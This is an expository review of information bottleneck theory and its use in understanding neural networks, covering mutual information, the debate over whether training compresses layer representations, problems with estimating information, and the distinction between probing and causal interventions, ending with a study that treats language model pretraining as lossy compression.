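# Information bottlenecks in neural networks: what they reveal about internal function and what they do not

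## Bottlenecks, bits and the difference between holding information and using it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of numerical steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern each step. No programmer chooses what the intermediate results stand for, so anyone who wants to know how a trained network reaches its answers has to work out their meaning afterwards.

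An information bottleneck is a point in a system through which only part of the input's information can pass. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed that a good representation keeps the information in the input that predicts a chosen target and discards the rest. Researchers later applied this principle to neural networks, because the information a stage keeps may indicate what that stage does. How strongly it does so depends on whether the network uses that information, which can't be determined from information theory alone.

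### Counting in bits

In 1948 Claude Shannon proposed to measure information by the uncertainty it removes. The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values X can take and the unit is the bit. Entropy is roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions that will settle the value of X, as Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explains it. It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

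A box holds four objects: a red square, a red disc, a blue square and a blue disc. Someone draws one at random, each with probability ¼. The entropy of the draw is 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions (is it red? is it square?) always identify the object. The colour alone has an entropy of 1 bit.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

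I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

The second term is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Mutual information is symmetric, it is zero exactly when A and B are independent, and it can detect dependences that a correlation coefficient can miss. Any reversible recoding of A or B leaves I(A;B) unchanged, so by this measure a text in a fixed cipher holds everything that the plain text held.

The other piece of theory is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y): processing Y, however cleverly, cannot add information about X. In a network whose layers T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on each work only from the layer before, this gives a chain,

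H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ I(X;T₃) ≥ …

and a matching chain for the target Y, which starts at I(X;Y). Whatever one layer loses about the target, no later layer can recover. The inequality concerns the true quantities, though, and Shwartz-Ziv points out that exact computation is feasible only for a limited set of problems with well-defined probability distributions. For most networks researchers have to estimate.

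### What the 1999 objective asks for

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, which measures how many bits a message needs but not which bits matter. When engineers compress a signal so far that they lose information, they need a distortion function, a rule that scores how bad each kind of loss is. By choosing the rule, they already decide which features of the signal count. Tishby and colleagues give the example of speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so the wave can be compressed a great deal without losing a word. But identifying the speaker requires other features of the wave, and nobody can write down the correct distortion function for either purpose.

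Their way out was to name a second variable. Let X be the input, Y the thing that one wants to know about, and T the compressed code (the 1999 paper writes it as X with a tilde). The code may depend on X, with some randomness allowed, and has no separate access to Y. The task is to choose the encoding rule p(t|x) that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term, I(X;T), is the size of the code, measured in bits about the input. The second, I(T;Y), is the number of bits the code carries about the target, and β sets how much those bits count relative to the code's size. At β = 0 the second term drops out, and the best code assigns every input to a single point. As β grows, the best code keeps finer detail. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, state the same problem with a threshold α in place of β, minimizing I(X;T)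 while keeping I(T;Y) at or above α.

The best encoding rule satisfies an equation that makes the logic visible:

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) · exp(−β · D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. An input x goes to code t with high probability when x and t give nearly the same prediction of the target. Two inputs that look nothing alike will share a code if they give the same prediction. The paper's main technical point is that this measure of distortion follows from the choice of Y and is not chosen by hand. The solution is implicit because p(y|t) depends on the encoding rule, so in practice one iterates towards it. Tishby and colleagues proved that the iteration converges, but not that it always reaches the same answer.

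The best code for each β is a point on the information plane, which has I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. These points trace a trade-off curve whose slope at each point is 1/β. The curve usually flattens as it rises, because the first bits about the input add the most information about the target. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy work through an exactly solvable case in which X and Y are jointly Gaussian. The best code is then a noisy linear projection of X, and β sets how many directions of X the projection includes. A direction enters once β passes 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of its variance that the target leaves unexplained. In their example, four directions with λ of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 enter at β of about 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10, the most predictive first. The curve stays smooth even though the number of dimensions in the code increases in jumps.

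### The box of four objects

Let the target be the colour of the object from the box. Five possible codes compare as follows.

| What the code reports | I(X;T), bits about the object | I(T;Y), bits about the colour | I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour and shape (a full copy) | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Colour on half the draws, a blank on the rest | ½ | ½ | ½(1 − β) |

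The colour code and the shape code are the same size, so a researcher who measured only I(X;T) could not tell them apart, even though the colour code predicts colour perfectly and the shape code is useless for it. The full copy predicts colour exactly as well as the colour code but uses one more bit, so it scores one bit worse at every value of β. The best code contains no information when β is below 1 and only the colour when β is above 1.

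The last row matters because colour is fully determined by the object. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that whenever the target is a fixed function of the input, the trade-off curve consists of two straight pieces. In this example it rises diagonally from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then runs flat to (2, 1). Increasing β does not trace this curve, because the solution stays at (0, 0) until β reaches 1, where all the codes along the diagonal tie, and then jumps to (1, 1). (Their paper attaches β to the other term, so their β is the reciprocal of the one here.) The tied codes include the one that tosses a coin and reports either the answer or nothing. That code is optimal by the formula, although it reflects no discovery about squares and discs.

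Kolchinsky and colleagues show that trivial codes of this kind exist at every point of the curve, and that the same problems approximately hold when the labels are slightly noisy. Most image classification datasets give each picture one correct label, so these results apply to much of ordinary machine learning. They also propose a different objective that recovers the whole curve, but we still can't infer that a representation is interesting because it is optimal.

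### Layers, streams and instruments

A network works in layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. The activation at a layer is the vector of numbers the network computes there for a given input. Most current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token position up through the layers. Researchers call that running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out what a layer does to it:

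new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update.

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial vector plus all the outputs added so far.

When a network uses attention, the data processing inequality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together. The vector at one position initially depends only on the token there (and perhaps its place in the sequence). Attention may then copy in a good deal of information about the rest of the text within a few layers, so a single vector can hold more information about the prompt as depth increases. A measurement at one position therefore can't show whether the network as a whole has lost information.

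The residual stream is itself a bottleneck. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel whose dimensions serve as bandwidth. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and they have to pass information through it to just as many neurons above. Elhage and colleagues call the stream's activations "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret. They suggest that the layers share the stream through superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, and they saw hints that some components free up space in the stream by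 writing the negative of what an earlier layer wrote.

Researchers have three main tools for studying what happens inside a neural network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as the colour of an object or the tense of a verb, from the network's activations, without changing the network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single items will be easier to interpret than single neurons. An intervention changes the activations during a run to see how the output changes. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by removing it and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Patching tests whether a component is sufficient by copying its activation from a run that contains some piece of information into a run that lacks it, and checking whether the behaviour appears.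 Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation, and other experiments add noise.

Studies of bottlenecks report capacity, meaning how much a representation can hold, in units that do not convert into one another:

- Bits: mutual information, or the length of the shortest adequate code.
- Dimensions: the count of numbers in the vector.
- Directions: the count of distinct features that a vector space stores, which superposition allows to exceed the count of dimensions.
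- Active items: how many dictionary entries are switched on at once, as in an SAE that allows only k of them.
- Share of variance: the fraction of an activation's variation that a reconstruction recovers, from 0 to 1.
- Share of tokens: the fraction of a text's tokens that someone can recover or predict from what came through.

A representation with fewer dimensions can hold more information. For example, a single number that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often holds 2 bits, while a thousand numbers that never change hold none.

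### Present, extractable, used

A layer can hold information that a particular decoder cannot fully extract, or that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose a layer uses a single number to encode the red square as 0, the blue square as 1, the red disc as 2 and the blue disc as 3. That number holds the full 1 bit of colour information, but whether colour can be extracted depends on the decoder. A linear probe on one number can only set a threshold, and the best threshold gets the colour right for three of the four objects. A decoder that checks whether the number is odd or even gets all four right. Now suppose that the rest of the network answers "square" when the number is below 1.5 and "disc" when it is above. The output then does not depend on colour, which an intervention would reveal. Changing the activation from 0 to 1 swaps red for blue without changing the shape, and the answer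 stays "square". Changing it from 0 to 2 swaps the square for a disc, and the answer becomes "disc".

The claim that a layer contains information is about that layer alone and can be stated in terms of mutual information. Whether the information is extractable also depends on the decoder, and "usable information" means what a specified, limited class of decoders can extract. The claim that the network's computation depends on the information is about the later layers. It requires causal evidence that changing the information inside the network changes the output in the way we would expect from its content.

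In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) distinguish how much information a layer holds from how easily it can be read. They measure the second with linear probes, which they compare to thermometers. By the data processing inequality, the deeper layers of an image classifier hold no more information about the label than the pixels do, but the label is easier to read from the deeper layers. Their example is a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph.

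Their experiment on handwritten digits demonstrates this most clearly. They attached linear probes along a small network before training, when its weights were still random. The probes' error on new digits fell from 8% to 2% as the image passed through the random layers. These layers had learned nothing and could not add information about the digits, so the whole improvement came from a change of format. In a trained 50-layer network for classifying photographs, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. That drop somewhat overstates the improvement, because Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image before fitting the probes, which reduced the raw input to three numbers.

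A successful probe shows that a property can be extracted from a network's representation, but not that the network itself extracts it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, remarks that early work largely assumed the second followed from the first. The review cites later intervention studies with mixed results, one concluding that probes can find features the model really uses and another that they do not always do so. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) accordingly separates correlational probes, which look for a property in the representation, from causal probes, which look for how the model uses it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list the fact that probes are correlational among the field's unsolved problems. Estimating the number of bits more accurately would not show whether the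 network uses the information. Barez and colleagues find information measures highly useful for tracking how a network encodes things, but add that they do not directly establish causal mechanisms.

A probe's accuracy may not even show that a representation contains a concept's feature, because the probe can use a correlated feature instead. In an experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the representation contained the feature for a network's main task but not the feature for a second concept. A probe for the second concept scored about 50%, which is chance, when the concept and the task were uncorrelated in the data. The probe's accuracy rose with the correlation, though the concept's own feature was still absent.

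Suppose that nine in ten red objects in the box are squares and nine in ten blue objects are discs, with red and blue still equally common. A code that reports only colour now has about 0.53 bits of mutual information with shape, and a probe can predict shape from it with 90% accuracy. The code does contain information about shape, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network represents shape separately from colour.

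### Measuring a layer and inserting a bottleneck

The analyses so far examine what one layer of a trained network holds, without changing the network. Researchers can also use the principle by building a narrow channel and seeing what information gets through. Shwartz-Ziv divides the literature the same way, into work that uses the bottleneck to analyse networks and work that makes it part of the training objective. The first group includes a 2015 theory of deep learning in which training itself drives layers towards the trade-off curve.

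The best-known method of the second kind is the variational information bottleneck of Alexander Alemi and colleagues. The network produces a noisy code instead of a definite vector, and the training loss penalises both wrong predictions and the divergence between the code's distribution for a given input and a fixed reference distribution. Averaged over inputs, that divergence is at least I(X;T), so reducing it limits the number of bits the code carries about the input. Other bottlenecks limit something else, such as the number of active dictionary items or the words available for a description, and some researchers fit the channel to an already trained network.

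A measurement on an existing layer describes the network of interest, but the result depends on the estimator or the probe. When researchers insert a bottleneck, they know the limit because they set it. If the output is preserved, the information that passed through was enough for the task, but the original network may never have operated under that limit. For example, if researchers put a one-bit channel into a network that sorts the loaded box by colour and train it well, the channel will carry colour. The network without the channel had room for both colour and shape, and it may have answered partly from shape, which is right nine times in ten. Only an intervention on that network could show whether it did.

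## Small classifiers: does training compress the input?

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the 1999 objective to neural networks, treating each layer as the compressed code and the label as the target. They argued that compression is "necessary for generalization", meaning good performance on inputs outside the training sample. If a layer can take K distinct values and the sample contains n examples, an estimate from the sample of the layer's information about the label can be off by an amount proportional to K/√n. K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), the layer's information about the input, so each extra bit doubles the possible error.

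"Necessary" is too strong, because the bound only limits the worst case. Only a layer that holds few bits about the input comes with a guarantee, but a network can generalise well without one. The paper also reported no experiment, only a hypothetical path across the information plane for the layers of a typical network. Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv looked for that path two years later.

### The 2017 experiment

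Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, chose a task small enough to enumerate every input. Each input is 12 binary digits representing 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so there are 4,096 possible inputs and H(X) is 12 bits. The label depends on a property that stays the same when the sphere rotates, and grouping inputs that are rotations of each other gives 64 groups. A code that kept only the group would need at most 6 bits, so the network could discard at least 6 bits without losing any information about the label. The label is slightly noisy, and the input contains about 0.99 bits of information about it.

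The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each hidden neuron took a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passed it through tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The training objective did not reward compression. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from a random batch of examples.

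Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated the information in a layer by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recording which bin each neuron's activation fell into. T is the list of these bin numbers. The same input always produces the same list, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of the lists over all 4,096 inputs. They trained 50 networks, each with its own random starting weights and training sample, for up to about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

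The networks took very similar paths. For the first few hundred epochs the layers gained information about the label, in what later papers call the fitting phase. For the thousands of epochs that remained, I(X;T) slowly fell. This was the compression phase. The change came at around epoch 350, when the training error had become small and the average weight update had shrunk below the random variation between batches. From then on, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued, the weights wander like diffusing particles, and the wandering erases every detail of the input that the network does not need to keep its training error low. They believed that this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. (A network overfits when it learns quirks of its sample that do not hold elsewhere.)

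One of their results fits poorly with that belief. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase removed information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression. Whether compression helped therefore depended on how much training data the network had.

They also concluded that attempts to interpret single weights or single neurons "can be meaningless", because very many different settings of the weights performed about equally well. This does not follow, because a neuron can have a definite function in one network even if many other networks perform equally well. Measuring mutual information could not reveal such a function anyway, since reversible recoding leaves mutual information unchanged.

 

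### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw both phases again. Then they replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the usual choice in practice, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so they placed 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations that occurred during training. The ReLU network also generalised well, but I(X;T) in its ReLU layers only rose. Using an estimator without bins, they found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images.

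Saxe and colleagues found that compression and generalisation can each occur without the other, which is evidence against compression causing generalisation. The original tanh network compressed and generalised, while a tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed and overfitted. They also trained networks of linear neurons, for which they could calculate the information exactly by assuming some added noise. One of these generalised well and another overfitted badly, and neither compressed.

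Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the diffusion account. When they computed every update from the full training set, which removes the randomness, tanh networks still compressed. The shift in the gradients that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had linked to compression also occurred in networks that never compressed. The reasoning behind the account also has a gap. Diffusion may make the weights vary more from one training run to the next, but that does not imply a higher H(X|T), which is the uncertainty about the input given the activations of one trained network.

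A network still benefits from ignoring inputs that are pure noise, and Saxe and colleagues tested whether it learns to do so. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the answer and 70 that did not. Information about the 70 rose briefly and then fell while the network was still fitting the other 30, but total information about the input showed no compression phase. As with colour and shape in the box of four objects, I(X;T) does not separate relevant bits from irrelevant ones, so a network can discard irrelevant information while the total grows.

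Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded during peer review on the public forum OpenReview. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still saw no such phases. Another group then built a new estimator, applied it to a ReLU network from the dispute and found both. By then the disagreement was largely about estimation. In a later version of their paper's abstract, Saxe and colleagues trace the 2017 claims to the assumptions needed to get a finite number.

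### Why the true information is infinite or constant

A tanh network without added noise is deterministic, and tanh never sends two different numbers to the same value. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that if the inputs to such a network vary continuously, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. This is because an exact real number has unlimited digits, and the layer preserves them. The theorem also covers several other common activation functions.

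If the inputs come from a finite list, I(X;T) is finite but changes only in jumps, when two inputs with different activations come to share the same one or two that shared one separate. In a tanh network with random starting weights this practically never happens, so every input keeps its own activation vector and I(X;T) stays at log₂ of the number of inputs.

With exact arithmetic, every tanh layer in the 2017 experiment has 12 bits of information about the input and 0.99 bits about the label at every epoch. These layers would therefore all stay at a single point on the information plane. The movement in the published plots comes from sorting the activations into bins to estimate the information.

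Even correct and finite mutual information values can't distinguish some networks that behave differently. Amjad and Geiger construct pairs of networks with identical values on both axes of the information plane. In one pair, a single threshold separates the classes in one network's output, while the other network's output needs a more complicated rule. In another pair, only one network is robust to small changes in the input.

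### One neuron and four bins

A single neuron can reproduce both phases. Let the input be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so H(X) is 2 bits. The neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies tanh. An observer sorts the output into four equal bins with edges at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Weight | Activations for the four inputs | Bins in use | Binned information | True information |
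|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.29, −0.10, 0.10, 0.29 | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.64, −0.24, 0.24, 0.64 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | −0.9999994, −0.987, 0.987, 0.9999994 | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

At the smallest weight, all four activations are close to zero and fall into the two middle bins. At the middle weight, each has its own bin. At the largest weight, tanh saturates (its curve is nearly flat), and the activations fall into the two outer bins. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the measured information would rise and then fall. Yet the four activations differ at every weight, so the exact value always identifies the input.

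The result also depends on the number of bins. With 30 bins, the sequence is 2, 2 and 1 bits, so it no longer rises before it falls. With 150 bins, it stays at 2 bits.

A ReLU neuron sends both negative inputs to zero, so it loses half a bit and holds 1.5 bits at any positive weight. With bins of width 0.5, the measured information is 0 bits at a weight of 0.2, about 0.8 at 0.5 and 1.5 at 5. This estimate only rises with the weight, even though the neuron discards information, whereas the tanh neuron appears to compress without losing any. Saxe and colleagues analysed a similar neuron with a normally distributed input and 30 bins. As the weight grew, the binned information rose and then fell towards 1 bit with tanh, but kept rising with ReLU.

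Binning treats activations in the same bin as identical, but the next layer may still distinguish them. For example, a neuron with a large enough weight can separate 0.987 from 0.9999994. Whether a particular network does this depends on its later weights.

### Networks that really lose information

Researchers can make I(X;T) depend on the weights by building the imprecision into the network. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) studies networks that add noise to their internal representations and pass the noisy values to later layers. Suppose the neuron above adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a weight of 5, its activations for the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 differ by about an eighth of that standard deviation, so the neuron transmits only about 1 bit.

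In such networks, I(X;T) can fall during training. Goldfeld and colleagues traced the fall to clustering, in which the representations of inputs from the same class move closer together until the noise makes them hard to distinguish. They showed that the binned estimates in earlier papers had measured this same clustering. They also found new evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

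It is uncertain how far this carries over to networks without noise. Researchers usually justify using the noisy network as a stand-in for the ordinary one by pointing out that a small amount of noise barely changes a layer's output. Lorenzen and colleagues object that the two kinds of network are qualitatively different. I(X;T) also depends on how much noise researchers choose to add.

Lorenzen and colleagues instead restricted the precision of the activations. In their main experiments, each neuron could take only 256 values (8 bits), and the network rounded its activations after every layer, including during training. The network therefore could not use any detail that rounding removed, and the researchers could compute the information exactly by counting states.

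They trained 50 such networks on the 2017 task for each activation function. The output layer compressed with both functions. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier layers stayed almost constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. So the original finding was not purely an artefact of binning, but under the exact calculation only the last hidden layer of the tanh networks compressed, and the critics were right that ReLU hidden layers did not.

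Lorenzen and colleagues trained 20 networks on MNIST, with ReLU hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Small compression phases appeared around epoch 1,500, which they took as a sign that the networks were representing images of the same digit more similarly. But the compression depended on the two-neuron layer. Two neurons with 256 values each have 65,536 joint states, fewer than the 70,000 images in MNIST, so some images had to share a state. The narrow layer also limited accuracy to around 90%. Networks with a wider bottleneck or none exceeded 95%, and their information was at its maximum in every layer but the last. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, gave the same trivial result.

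Varying the precision of the activations gave perhaps the most useful evidence about function. With ordinary 32-bit activations, almost no information disappeared between layers. With 4-bit activations, the plots resembled the old binned ones, but the networks fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues infer that binning ignores detail the network needs. This is closer to a causal test than anything in the original dispute, though low precision may also lower performance by making training harder.

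### Larger networks

In wide layers, binning fails in the opposite direction. Li and Liu (2019), in *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks with tanh on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. They saw no compression, even though tanh was supposed to produce it. Their estimate for every convolutional layer was about 13.3 bits, which is log₂ of the 10,000 images they measured. They concluded that these layers capture almost all the information about the input. That may well be true, but the estimate is weak evidence for it, because a layer with thousands of activations has so many combinations of bins that each image gets its own, whatever the layer has learned.

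Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, tried to avoid the problem by shrinking the data before measuring it. They added a little noise after each layer of a convolutional MNIST classifier. They then used an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code, to reduce each image to 4 numbers. For each layer's output, they kept only the 4 directions of greatest variance. A conventional estimator can handle vectors that short. The method performed well on artificial images for which they knew the right answer.

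The classifier showed no clear large-scale compression phase. Information about the input rose and fell, and the number of rises and falls seemed to differ between layers. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss. This timing counts against the 2017 account, in which compression starts only after the error has become small.

Butakov and colleagues prove that, for any amount of information shared by two variables, there are cases in which their method's linear reduction destroys all of it, even when that reduction has the lowest possible reconstruction error. Suppose a layer has one direction with large random variation and another with small variation that encodes the colour of an object. Reducing the layer to one dimension keeps the large variation and drops the colour. Their estimates therefore rest on the assumption that what matters for the task also accounts for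 much of the variance.

### Geometric compression

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, tabulated 20 entries from the literature. Six reported compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the five came from Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi, who studied infinitely wide networks, for which calculating the information is feasible.

Geiger explains the disagreement by arguing that most of the plots show geometric compression, in which the activations shrink towards one another or gather in clusters, while the true I(X;T) often cannot have fallen. One example in the review has 512 data points in four equally common classes. The estimate is 9 bits if the bins are so fine that every point has its own, 2 bits if each class forms a cluster inside its own bin, and 0 if the bins are so coarse that all the points share one. Enlarging the bins has the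 same effect as shrinking all the activations. Estimators that add noise or smooth the data behave the same way, with the noise width in place of the bin width.

This accounts for several results that would be odd if the estimates measured true mutual information. ReLU activations tend to spread out during training, so their binned information rises. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can make ReLU networks show compression, perhaps because it leaves many neurons inactive. In a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons, the estimate for the fourth layer stayed above the estimate for the third. The data processing inequality rules that out for true mutual information. The estimate was higher because the fourth layer is wider and had more bins to fill.

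Clustering by class can also produce both phases. As the classes separate, a bin gives more information about the label, and as each class tightens, it gives less about the individual input. Geiger therefore thinks the information plane is still worth plotting to show this geometry. But planes made with different estimators are not comparable, even when their axes have the same names, and the same caution applies to later reports of these two phases in language models.

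When the members of each class lie close together and far from other classes, a simple rule can separate the classes. Clustering therefore shows something about a classifier's computation, but not which features the network used to group the inputs. A network that recognises red squares by colour and one that recognises them by shape could form equally tight clusters.

Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. Convolutional networks that keep nearly all the information about their inputs still classify very well, so compression cannot be necessary. It may still be sufficient under some conditions. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) derives bounds on generalisation that scale with the degree of information bottleneck rather than the number of parameters. Like the 2015 argument,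 an upper bound of this kind gives reason to expect networks that compress to generalise well, but does not show how other networks will perform.

### The limits of estimators

A better estimator would not have fixed the original plots, because for a deterministic tanh network it would converge on the constant 12 bits. The quality of the estimator matters a great deal in networks where the information is finite and varies, but no estimator is good for all finite datasets. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a simple argument for why estimation is difficult. If each variable has a range of size A and the joint distribution has details of size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K samples, where K is the total number of dimensions. For A/a = 2 and K = 20, (A/a)^K is already about a million. Traditional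 methods often fail beyond roughly 10 dimensions.

Newer estimators train a neural network to distinguish true pairs of X and Y from random pairings, but they also have faults. One popular method, InfoNCE, cannot return more than the logarithm of its batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Another, SMILE, tends to overestimate when the true value is high. With limited data, both can overfit, so that the estimate on the training data keeps rising past the true value with no visible sign of a problem. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend also tracking the estimate on held-out data and stopping training when that estimate peaks.

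Under the right conditions, these methods can work on high-dimensional data. Abdelaleem and colleagues encoded 10 underlying variables in vectors of 500 numbers and, with unlimited data, recovered the mutual information accurately, though InfoNCE was accurate only up to its ceiling. They argue that success requires data with a similarly simple structure, an estimator flexible enough to find it, and enough samples to cover the underlying variables. Researchers studying a trained network seldom know in advance whether its activations have such a structure.

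Some bad estimates are easy to catch by comparing them with the network's accuracy. One study in Geiger's review estimated that the last layer of a digit classifier held about 1 bit of information about the label, although the network was 96.93% accurate. With ten equally common digits, that accuracy requires about 3 bits.

Saturation is harder to deal with. Abdelaleem and colleagues passed 10-dimensional variables through fixed random networks whose units flatten out on one side, whereas tanh units flatten out on both. Every estimator they tested gave values that were too low, even with unlimited data. They attribute the error to the flat regions, where the transformation is hard to invert.

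## Language model pretraining measured as compression

Most of the networks in that dispute were small image classifiers. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the same theory to language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They argue that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, is best seen as lossy compression. They propose that it keeps the information that helps with prediction and loses the rest, much as an MP3 encoder drops frequencies that people can't hear. In a companion essay, *i am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin (2026) grants that the idea is old and presents the quantitative demonstration as new.

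### Soft entropy

The 2017 method of binning every neuron separately multiplies the memory needed by the number of bins, which is impractical for a model with 64 layers of 5,120 dimensions. Conklin and colleagues instead used an estimator called soft entropy, which comes from Conklin's 2025 thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Divide each activation vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
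2. Draw 100 reference directions at random.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between each activation and each reference direction. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Divide the cosines by a constant called the temperature and apply softmax, a function that turns them into 100 positive shares adding up to 1. The nearest reference directions get the largest shares.
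5. Average the shares over all token positions in all the texts.
6. Take the entropy of the 100 averages and divide it by log 100, the largest value it could have.

The result is close to 1 when activations point in all directions equally often, and lower when they concentrate in a few. Averaging it over the layers gives H(Z) for the whole model.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a fixed temperature would make activations in wide models look more evenly spread than those in narrow ones. Conklin and colleagues therefore set the temperature to roughly 1/√(2d ln 100), where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 4,096 that is about 0.005, so each activation is assigned mostly to a handful of reference directions.

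To estimate information about a label X, such as the current token, they repeat steps 5 and 6 using only the positions with that label. Then

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ p(x) H(Z|X=x).

The estimate is high if knowing the token greatly narrows down the direction of the activation. It is expressed as a fraction of its maximum, log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The highest token-level value among the openly available models was 0.15, which is about 1 bit. A layer that identified each of 50,000 equally common tokens would hold 15.6 bits of information about the token, but this estimator could register at most 6.6. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing models but do not measure how many bits a layer holds. Conklin and colleagues describe their estimates as relative to a sample of text and do not claim to have measured the entropy of a model's true distribution of activations.

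*Information Structure in Mappings* tested the estimator on Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, for which the exact entropy has a formula, and found small errors. Soft entropy was more accurate than full binning and slightly less accurate than clustering, which takes far more computation. According to the thesis, however, the comparison required a conversion that may itself add errors, and mixtures of Gaussians would resemble real activations more closely than single Gaussians do.

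### A few tokens in place of the whole context

A language model's input at any position is all the text so far. Most long contexts occur only once in a sample, so nobody can estimate how activations vary given a particular context. Conklin and colleagues therefore replace the context with its last one, two, three or four tokens (token, bigram, trigram and quadgram), a simplification related to back-off in older work on language modelling.

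The target Y has the same number of tokens as X, starting just after the current position. In "the cat sat on the mat", the bigram labels at "sat" are "cat sat" for X and "on the" for Y. Z is the activation at "sat" for any choice of labels. Y can extend past the next token because attention lets later positions use the activation at "sat", so errors in later predictions also affect how the model learns to compute it.

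Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. Their summary measure, optimality, is the ratio

optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z).

A ratio of 1 means that the activations carry as much information about the coming tokens as about the recent ones.

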